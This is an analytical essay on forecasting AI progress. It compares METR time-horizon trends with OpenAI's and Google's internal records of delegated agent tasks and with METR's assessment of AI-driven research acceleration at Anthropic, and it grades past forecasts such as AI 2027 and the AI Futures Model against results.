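Work that has to meet several requirements can stay unusable for a long time while a system improves at each one. Suppose a submission has to meet five independent requirements. A system that meets each one half the time produces usable work 3% of the time. The usable share rises to 33% if the system meets each requirement 80% of the time, and to 77% at 95%. A forecaster who counted only usable submissions would see almost no progress at first and then a great deal. Counting only passed tests would lead the forecaster to expect useful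 work too early.

The total failure probably overstates the problem for software in general. Both projects have strict standards, METR used simple software to run the model, and the model is long out of date. Still, METR took the jobs from a trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower, and time spent repairing drafts may partly explain the slowdown.

Test tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on messier tasks of the same length, but that success had improved at a similar pace on cleaner and messier tasks. This suggests that messiness delays progress by a roughly fixed amount. However, their longer tasks had an average of only 3.2 of the 16 messy properties, whereas writing a good research paper might have 9 to 15, so the trend is weak evidence about work that messy.

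### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

Records of AI agents inside companies cover messier work, because employees choose the tasks. OpenAI published records of tasks its researchers gave coding agents at work, first in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and then in a follow-up with the same main title (November 18, 2026). In the September analysis, another AI agent estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. The analysis excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome.

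The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures for two ranges of task length.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Rise in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9-fold |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6-fold |

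If we treat every task as having the middle length of its band, we can use METR's formula to convert these rates into rough time horizons. The estimated 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, so it doubled every five months. The best models had reached those levels on METR's own tasks in early 2025 and August 2025, which puts OpenAI's agents a little over a year behind the benchmark at both dates. A steady lag helps forecasters, but two bands and two dates can't establish that it will last.

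Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model and delivering its answers to users). In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) describes the agents as stumbling on "core software engineering" in the second case, but that label is too broad for one specialised kind of code.

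According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's programming tool Codex had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human direction explains much of the apparent gap between that claim and a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful attempts at tasks of that length involved at least one human intervention.

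Some of the best evidence of practical use doesn't depend on estimates of task length. Several OpenAI teams held sessions to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions, because agents had become good at this kind of troubleshooting.

### Do people delegate harder tasks as agents improve?

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, in which case the success rate can stay flat while the agents improve. Suppose that in March researchers delegate 80 routine tasks and 20 open-ended ones, and agents succeed at 50% of the routine tasks and 5% of the open-ended ones. The overall success rate is 41%. By October the agents succeed at 70% of routine tasks and 20% of open-ended ones, but researchers now delegate 40 routine tasks and 60 open-ended ones, so the overall rate is 40%. Sorting tasks by length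 removes this effect only if open-ended tasks are also longer.

Conversely, the success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents, because researchers may learn which jobs agents do well and stop giving them the rest.

*The Shift to Agentic AI*, a 2026 study of Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found evidence that users were making more ambitious requests. The share of individual account holders who submitted at least one task estimated to need more than eight hours of human work had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year. Part of that rise could come from heavier use. If 1% of requests are that long, someone who makes 10 requests has about a 10% chance of submitting a long one, and someone who makes 100 has a 63% chance. But OpenAI's September report also found that its own researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often, so the recorded success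 rates probably understate how much the agents improved.

### Designing evaluations and grading arguments

Companies' records depend on what employees happen to ask for. Kinniment and colleagues instead gave models a fixed set of tasks that require judgment and are relevant to automating AI research, in an update METR published two days after OpenAI's report. The tasks included designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, and models fell short on both.

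METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Both verdicts can be right if the bar is a minimum standard of competence, because METR may still learn nothing it wants to know from a competent proposal.

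An improvement from clearly below a bar to just above it has no natural unit. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about tenfold in a year, but nobody can say whether the improvement is larger or smaller than that. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Human graders' standards can also change. A proposal that impressed METR's staff in 2025 might seem ordinary to them in 2026. Testers could correct for this by mixing old and new submissions and hiding which is which. Experts disagree about philosophical arguments, which makes those harder to grade. A model whose scores differ from people's may have worse judgment, or it may weigh the same considerations differently.

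METR found continued rapid growth in software, and these results don't refute that trend. However, they make it risky to assume the same growth in research as a whole, which also requires people to choose good questions and recognise useful answers.

### A 33-fold gap

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses companies' internal records to argue against forecasting from benchmarks. Naam converts the scores of each company's models on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons, then compares these with horizons for the work that employees delegate. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

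Naam also compares both companies with the strongest model available on September 1, for which the same conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes. These larger ratios are less informative than the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps because they compare one company's best model with work that other companies' models did.

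The internal figure is plausible. OpenAI's two October success rates imply an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, not far from Naam's 12.

Naam draws two conclusions, and the first is better supported than the second. The first is that people are badly mistaken if they read a benchmark horizon as the length of real task an AI system can handle. The second is that real abilities are growing much more slowly than forecasts imply. Naam bases the second on OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which grew far less between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

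By the rough calculation above, OpenAI's 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold between March and October, while its 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% horizon grew less because success rose by almost as many points on the longer tasks as on the shorter ones, which flattened the success curve. The 80% figure is also too sensitive to support inferring a slowdown. If the October success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would barely change.

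### Are the two horizons comparable?

METR's human times come from people new to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as regular staff on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the code, a ratio in that range would reduce the 33-fold gap to roughly 2- to 7-fold. No published timings show whether they are.

The estimates of task length are also noisy. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) found that about 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Such errors put some hard tasks among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones, which flattens the success curve and shortens the 80% horizon. If OpenAI's October curve were really as steep as its March one, its 80% horizon would be about twice as long.

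But METR's benchmark horizons have the same bias. Alternative curves raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%, partly because METR's usual curve is very sensitive to a capable model failing a very easy task. In one check, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Correcting only the benchmark horizons would therefore widen Naam's gap.

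Impossible tasks are another of the objections that Naam lists. METR checks its tasks in advance, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that can't be fixed, or to test an idea that needs data nobody has. Let $q$ be the share of requests that no system could complete. The length at which overall success is $p$ becomes

$$t_p=h\left(\frac{1-q}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon on possible tasks. The table shows the effect for a system with a two-hour horizon and $\beta=1$.

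| Impossible requests | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 10% | 96 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 15% | 84 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 20% | 72 minutes | none |

If 15% of the requests at OpenAI were impossible, the measured 80% horizon would be a quarter of what it would be without them, and correcting for this would shrink a 33-fold gap to about eightfold. If 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. A fixed share of impossible requests would also slow the growth of the 80% horizon, however quickly agents improved at the rest.

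Graders and rules also differ. METR's task writers settle every ambiguity before a model starts. In internal use, an employee may step in to supply a missing detail or because she has changed her mind, and OpenAI's November figures then don't count the task as an unaided success, which lowers the success rate. An AI grader may have the opposite effect by accepting work that a person would reject, as the automatic tests did in METR's 2025 comparison. Internal success rates would then be too high, and the true gap would be larger than Naam's.

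Another objection is that Anthropic might be far ahead of its rivals. That could explain part of the 133-fold gap but not the 33-fold one, which compares OpenAI's models with OpenAI's own records. The Epoch index might also convert poorly into hours, but METR measured GPT-6 Astra directly at about a working week at 50% success. That is still roughly 18 times the October figure for OpenAI's agents, although employees did not use only the strongest model.

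At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an 18-fold gap takes only 15 months to close, and a 33-fold gap takes 18 months. Both of Naam's internal horizons fall between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get harder for machines across that range. If delegated tasks follow the same pattern, a small gain in ability could lengthen those horizons considerably.

Naam is therefore right that a benchmark horizon doesn't directly measure the length of job a company can hand over to an AI. Showing that growth is slower would take results on the same tasks, graded the same way, over a longer period.

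### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that AI agents are speeding up AI research substantially. METR had deep access to Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Agents as limited as a 12-minute horizon suggests should not be speeding up research that much.

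The Rundown AI reports that the pace on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a wider interval for overall progress, from about 1.3 to 3. METR judged that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

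Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help researchers would need for progress to double. She had no part in the assessment. More computing power also improves models, so if its growth has not changed, better algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration, and progress on them must be two to three times as fast. That progress depends on researchers' labour $L$ and on computing power for experiments $K$. If they matter equally,

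$$\text{algorithmic progress}\propto\sqrt{L\times K}$$

and, with $K$ unchanged, making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate is tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

A tenfold speed-up would require AI to accelerate nearly all of a researcher's work. If a tenth of the work still went at its old speed, the whole would be only ten times as fast even if AI did the rest instantly. Judgment and checking results would have to take up very little of the original working day, or AI would have to speed them up too. The staff's estimate may be honest but reflect the parts of the job where they notice the help most.

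The doubling also has other possible explanations. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Each company had one such acceleration, so Anthropic's may have come from the same training methods, adopted later. If coding agents were responsible, OpenAI's progress should have sped up again once it had good agents of its own.

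dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits well. METR's assessment argues against a jump alone, but the public data can't easily separate a jump with moderate acceleration from a lasting doubling.

The assessment is weaker evidence about real work than its subject suggests. The main public measure is an internal version of the Epoch index, so the doubling is itself a benchmark result. METR's conclusion that AI caused the doubling is about real research, but outsiders have seen the least evidence for that part.

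A low unaided success rate is nevertheless compatible with a substantial speed-up. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes her 15 minutes. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and she does the failed tasks herself, her expected time is

$$0.25+0.54\times3=1.87\text{ hours}$$

so she works 1.6 times as fast. She can also do something else while the agent runs, and more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. If explaining and checking take an hour and a half, however, her expected time is 3.12 hours, and the agent slows her down. The same success rate can therefore help one team and burden another, depending on how easily people can spot bad work.

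Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this supervised use. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which may be too favourable, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

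### Gains across other jobs

Most of this evidence comes from companies that build AI and from people who write software. *Rising Tides* (Mertens et al., April 2026) covers a much broader range of work, drawing on thousands of evaluations by workers. The time a task takes people predicted AI success poorly, and performance improved on short and long tasks alike, rather than on short tasks first. OpenAI's records show similarly even improvement, though only across two neighbouring bands of task length.

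A forecast in hours describes progress poorly when a system improves by similar amounts on short and long tasks. Suppose a system succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks and its success curve is nearly flat ($\beta=0.2$), so that it succeeds at 40% of eight-hour tasks. If its success rate on one-hour tasks rises to 65%, its rate on eight-hour tasks rises by a similar amount, to 55%, but its 50% horizon rises from 1 hour to 22. With METR's steeper curve ($\beta=1$), the same gain on one-hour tasks would raise the horizon only to 1 hour 51 minutes.

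A manager would see a 22-fold longer horizon as only 15 more successes in every hundred tasks. For this kind of work, a forecaster would do better to extrapolate the success rate itself, and to have the same workers grade old and new systems without knowing which is which.

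## How forecasters allow for uneven ability, and how they have fared

Forecasters can extrapolate a success rate only once systems have begun to succeed. For tasks that every system still fails, they need some other assumption about when progress will start, and the main forecasting methods differ most in this assumption.

### Judging new tasks by old ones

The simplest assumption is that machines will next master the tasks most similar to those they already do. In the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) gives several examples of forecasts based on this assumption. In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, reasoning that computers do well when a programmer can write out the procedure in advance. That was a fair description of most software at the time, but over the next decade neural networks learned to do many things for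 which nobody can write out a procedure.

In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers. If an expert says 10%, the remaining 90% will take another 180 years at the same pace. Hanson's method put human-level ability a century or more away. It assumes steady progress on a scale based only on the experts' judgment.

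The economist Daron Acemoglu made a more careful estimate of this type in 2024. About 20% of American work, measured by wages, was exposed to language models, and automating it would be profitable in about 23% of cases, or 4.6% of all work. Labour makes up about half the cost of those tasks, and AI would cut that labour cost by 30%, so the tasks would become 15% cheaper and the same money would buy about 17.6% more output. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives a gain of 0.8% over ten years, close to Acemoglu's own figure of 0.7%.

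Erdil considers this estimate reasonable for slightly better versions of 2024's language models, but it leaves out every task that systems could not yet do. If new abilities raised both the exposed share and the worthwhile share to 60%, the same calculation would give 6.3%.

All these estimates assume that AI's present pattern of strengths and weaknesses is roughly permanent, with some growth at the edges. Erdil accepts that extrapolation often works well for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, but he objects to using it for tasks that AI can't yet do at that level.

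### Forecasting from computing power and data

For tasks that no current system can do, Erdil prefers to start from the resources a brain needs. Ray Kurzweil did this in 1999, when he estimated the brain's computing power at $10^{16}$ operations a second, applied Moore's law, and predicted human-level AI in 2029.

Erdil's version separates computation, data and learning algorithms. If a brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, a 30-year-old, who has lived for about $10^9$ seconds, has used $10^{24}$ operations to learn everything she knows. The largest AI training runs passed that figure around 2023. For most tasks, developers also have at least as much data as a person meets in a lifetime. On this view, they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. The size of the human genome suggests that such an algorithm would fit into 100 megabytes, and physical limits suggest that evolution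 used fewer than $10^{45}$ operations to find it.

Nobody knows how much computation developers would need for the same search, so Erdil spreads the probability evenly over the powers of ten between what they have used so far and $10^{45}$. He expects the cumulative total to grow 1,000-fold, or three powers of ten, by 2030. If developers have used $10^{30}$ operations so far, fifteen powers of ten remain, so the chance of success by 2030 is 3/15, or 20%. If they have used $10^{26}$, it is 3/19, or 16%. Erdil halves the 20% to allow for errors in the reasoning, then argues that the true figure is higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training.

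The 20% depends mostly on the assumption of an even spread, and little evidence supports that assumption over others. Lowering the upper limit from $10^{45}$ to $10^{40}$ raises the 20% to 30%.

The method does include a theory of why ability is uneven. Machines should do well early on tasks where they have more data than people and where evolution has not made people especially efficient. Erdil therefore expected scientific reasoning to yield before perception and movement. Eloundou and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded in 2023 that tasks requiring scientific skills were more likely to resist language models. The mathematical proofs of 2026 favour Erdil's ordering, but the ordering does not show when machines will acquire each ability. Moravec, who also started from the brain's computing power, expected household robots by 2010.

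### A benchmark date plus time for the gaps

Forecasters can also estimate when systems will saturate a benchmark, then add time for each difference between the benchmark and real work. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) drew on a forecast of this kind in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, but their medians were somewhat later because the distribution had a long tail of late dates.

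Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did a similar calculation after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. He expected time horizons to double every 170 days, so that models would reach 80% success on month-long tasks in about four years. He guessed that full automation of research engineering would take about two more years, which gives a date of August 2031.

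At one doubling every 170 days, there are between eight and nine doublings in four years. At the more recent rate of one every 3.6 months, the same number would take about 2.6 years. The two-year gap is a guess and stays the same, so faster progress on the benchmark raises its share of the total forecast from a third to more than two fifths.

This method accounts only for the gaps in ability that the forecaster can list. Leaving one out makes the forecast date too early. Adding the gaps one after another can make the date too late, because developers may be closing them while the benchmark score is still rising. The lag formula helps when a weak domain has a measured horizon, but skills such as choosing a research question don't have one.

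### Horizons that grow faster than exponentially

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts dates for several milestones in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). One is the automated coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group's forecast for this milestone was three to five years later than in its previous model, largely because it now expected AI to speed up research less before then.

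The model extends METR's time horizon but allows each doubling to be easier or harder than the one before. One argument for easier doublings is that an AI that matched people at everything would have an infinite horizon, because it would not start to fail beyond some length of task. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point. A more modest argument is that someone who can manage a six-month project already has most of the skills for a two-year one.

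A reader objected on the AI Futures Project's blog that even a superintelligence is a finite system, so its horizon might grow from 10 years to 100 and then 1,000 but would never become infinite. The group agreed that ordinary exponentials are much more common, but argued that this trend is an exception. Later doublings may also be harder because models learn by practising, and they can't practise often on a task if a single attempt takes weeks.

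The effect of this choice is easy to calculate. Let the first doubling take $D$ months and each later one take $r$ times as long as the one before. The time for $n$ doublings is

$$T=D\,\frac{1-r^{n}}{1-r}\quad(r\neq1),\qquad T=nD\quad(r=1)$$

If $r$ is below 1, even infinitely many doublings take only $D/(1-r)$ months. With $D=4$ and $r=0.9$, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

Suppose the best system had an 80% horizon of one hour at the start of 2026, and an automated coder needs a horizon of 2,048 hours, about a working year. The horizon must then double eleven times, and the first doubling takes four months.

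| Each doubling takes | First three doublings | All eleven | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | 9.8 months | 18 months | July 2027 |
| 10% less | 10.8 months | 27 months | April 2028 |
| The same time | 12 months | 44 months | September 2029 |
| 10% more | 13.2 months | 74 months | March 2032 |
| 20% more | 14.6 months | 129 months | September 2036 |

After about a year of data, the rows for 10% less and 10% more differ by only 2.4 months in the second column, but their final dates are almost four years apart. A year of measurements can't show which row is right, because METR has usually been uncertain about a single horizon by a factor of two in each direction, which is one doubling, or four months.

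In the actual model, changing this setting alone moves the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050, according to METR. The range is wider than in the table partly because the model counts doublings against effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) instead of months. Growth in computing power slows in the model after about 2030, which makes the late dates even later.

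The target horizon is uncertain too. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo lowered, from three years to one, his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the example above, returning to three years would add two months to the forecast if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, six months if all doublings take the same time, and more than four years if each takes 20% more time than the last.

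Horizons were doubling about as fast in November 2026 as in January, so the data look like a plain exponential so far. But estimates of the doubling time average over many models, so a change would be slow to show up in them.

This method is most optimistic in how it treats uneven ability. It uses a single horizon to represent all of coding, and if growth in that horizon speeds up, the method predicts that the systems' remaining weaknesses at long tasks will disappear faster and faster.

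### Unevenness as a number in the model

Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original time-horizon paper, dropped the horizon altogether in a rival model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. It follows the fraction $f$ of AI research tasks that AI can do:

$$f=\frac{1}{1+(E_{50}/E)^{v}}$$

Here $E$ is effective compute, $E_{50}$ is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ is larger when the tasks are more similar in difficulty for machines. If the tasks were all equally hard for machines, AI would take over all of them at the same time. The more they differ in difficulty, the longer AI takes to reach the last ones.

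Kwa puts $1/v$ between 1.5 and 4.2. Going from half of the tasks to 99% requires about 1,000 times as much effective compute at 1.5, and about 240 million times as much at 4.2. The model starts with computing power growing 2.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that rate held, these increases would take 2.7 and 7.5 years. In Kwa's simulations, faster research shortens these times and slower growth in computing power lengthens them. The median date for reaching 99% is in 2032.

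Kwa chose a curve that never reaches 100%, to be conservative, so the model gives no date for the last task. The parameter values are "basically educated guesses", and Kwa doubts that anyone can test the model on older data, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

The AI Futures Project later came to share some of Kwa's doubts about horizons. In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project called it unclear which time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. It now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If $u$ is the uplift now, $u^*$ the uplift at which an automated coder arrives, and $u-1$ doubles every $D$ months, the wait is

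$$T=D\log_2\frac{u^*-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20, which would be reached in 21 months, in May 2028. Anthropic's staff had reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey, and using that figure with a doubling time of 3.5 months gives May 2027. Kokotajlo thought 1.04 was roughly a lower bound on the current uplift, because a METR trial had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, and METR believed that these figures were too low. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030. This three-year range is wide for one disputed measurement, but much narrower than the 22-year range from forecasts based on the growth of horizons.

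The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found the agreement striking, but it is less so because the same few people chose the parameters for all three and, as the group acknowledged, may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. All three methods also concern programming, so their agreement is not evidence about other abilities.

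### Forecasts of the time horizon

Forecasts of the time horizon are the best documented, because several people who follow it closely wrote down numerical predictions. The November 2026 results are for systems such as GPT-6 Astra, whose horizon of about a working week counts here as 40 hours.

| Forecaster | Made in | Prediction for the 50% horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | March 2025 | 167 hours (a working month) in 2030 | on course for mid-2027 |
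| Greenblatt | early 2025 | fast progress, perhaps 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Greenblatt | August 2025 | doubling every 170 days, so about 15 hours by November 2026 | about 40 hours |
| METR staff poll | late 2025 | by the end of 2026, a 68% chance of passing 16 hours and 29% of passing 32 | about 40 hours in November |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | about 40 hours in November |
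| Cotra | March 2026 | over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | about 40 hours in November |

Cotra's January forecast is the best documented. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, at about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing that trend would give somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

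By November, the result was near the top of her January range and well below her March guess. A stronger model may still reach a longer horizon before the year ends, but at one doubling every 3.6 months, 40 hours in late November would grow to only about 50 by the end of December.

Neither error had much to do with which tasks people find hard. Extending the fast trend from five hours in January would have given about 45 hours for the end of the year. Cotra instead relied on the slope since 2019, then reacted to one very uncertain measurement. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon lay close to the straight line through earlier models, so some of the jump in its 50% horizon was probably noise.

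Greenblatt made the same two mistakes in the opposite order. After progress in the first half of 2025 was slower than he had thought plausible, he cut his probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. Horizons then grew faster than he expected. Both forecasters moved towards the latest result, and their next error was in the opposite direction.

The METR poll was informal, with 12 answers to one question and 10 to the other. The answers were conditional on METR still reporting horizons at the end of 2026. Their implied median was a little over 20 hours, close to Cotra's, and it seems to have been low for the same reason.

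Forecasters who relied on horizons also misjudged when AI would speed up research. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that AI companies would double their pace of research and development once models had horizons of about six months, in early 2028. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had already doubled by October 2026, when the best published horizon was about a week. Six months is 26 times as long, a gap that would take about 17 months to close at the recent rate of progress. Anthropic's unreleased models are stronger than its public ones, but probably not by that much. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. These forecasters allowed too much time between benchmark results and useful work, at least for work that skilled people supervise.

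### *AI 2027* against events

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario by comparing each quantity's actual pace with the pace they had predicted. In February 2026, progress averaged about 65% of the predicted pace. By August it was 70% to 90%, depending on the measures included.

The scenario has AI taking over all coding at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 32 months, until late 2027. This estimate assumes that everything runs late by the same proportion, but the separate grades show that it did not.

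Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose more slowly than the scenario predicted, reaching 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of 85%. The median forecast in a separate survey was also too high, at 88% for the end of the year against an actual 81%. The benchmark's faulty problems explain part of this, because they may have capped legitimate scores at about 84%, below both forecasts. But 74.5% was well below that cap, so progress was also slower than forecasters expected.

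METR's 80% time horizon grew about as fast as in a typical run of the group's model (1.04 times the pace), but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The scenario's predictions about everyday office tasks held up well. It described agents in mid-2025 that could order a burrito or add up a month's expenses but would struggle to attract many users. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released that July, closely fitted this description.

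In August 2026, the estimated speed-up of AI research was much further behind schedule than most other measures, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of what the speed-up was when they wrote the scenario. Three months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, they put it five months ahead of schedule. Research probably did accelerate over that period, but such a large change in three months also suggests that the speed-up is very hard to estimate.

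### Too slow on hard tasks, too fast on easy ones?

If forecasters expect machines to master tasks in order of how hard people find them, their forecasts should underestimate progress on tasks that people find hard but programs can grade, and overestimate progress on tasks that people find easy.

Some well-known forecasts support the half about tasks people find easy. The household robots Moravec predicted did not arrive on time, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, predicted almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that full self-driving was about a year away. Musk's repeated forecasts count as one case, though, and he had a financial incentive to be optimistic because Tesla was selling the cars.

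The pattern mostly fails on the hard half. The table above has six forecasts about software tasks, and the SWE-bench predictions bring the total to eight. Four were too slow and four were too fast (counting Cotra's March guess as a miss), which is the split expected from chance. The eight results also aren't independent, because all four findings of "too slow" depend on METR's November figure. If GPT-6 Astra's true horizon were 20 hours instead of 40, Cotra's January median would have been slightly high and the METR poll about right.

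There are counterexamples among easy tasks as well. Erdil reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do. The table does not mention question answering or reading comprehension, which most adults manage without effort, and anyone extrapolating from it would have underestimated progress on both. The ARC Prize Foundation's forecast of progress on its simple video games was also too slow, as GPT-6 Astra's performance soon showed.

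Mathematics should be the clearest test, but few people made numerical forecasts. In March 2025, Anthropic told the American government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including mathematics and biology, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why Greenblatt was sceptical. Each side now has some evidence in its favour. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but in the same month METR's staff did not find any of the evaluations designed by models useful.

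Ease of checking separates these cases better than human difficulty does. The 2025 essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argued that METR's trend might not hold, partly because developers can train on whatever a benchmark can check. The trend has held on METR's own tasks. But the essay also noted that, although checkable problems are generally easy, some famous open problems in mathematics are exceptions, and AI made its most impressive progress on such problems.

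Programming shows the same effect within a single field. Cotra notes that by early 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, very precisely specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months, although the best models had horizons of hours on METR's tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) forecast that by the end of 2026, AIs would have 50% horizons of years to decades on large software jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but 90% horizons of only hours or days. If the 50% horizon is one working year and the 90% horizon is two working days, METR's formula gives a $\beta$ of about 0.45, roughly half its usual value, so a job's length would be a poor guide to whether the system succeeds.

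The quick-checking explanation also fits the physical cases, where trials are slow and costly. But an explanation that fits a dozen cases is easy to find once their outcomes are known. A proper test would sort forecasting questions by human difficulty and ease of checking before anyone knows the answers. Even if forecasters underestimated the speed of progress on three quarters of gradable tasks, the test would need about 25 independent questions to have a good chance of distinguishing that rate from chance.

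### The estimates of November 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts again five days after METR's report on Anthropic. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% under even the most aggressive version of the project's model.

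They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. The term means an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, saw only a 50% chance of such an AI arriving before 2029.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
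| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to study | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

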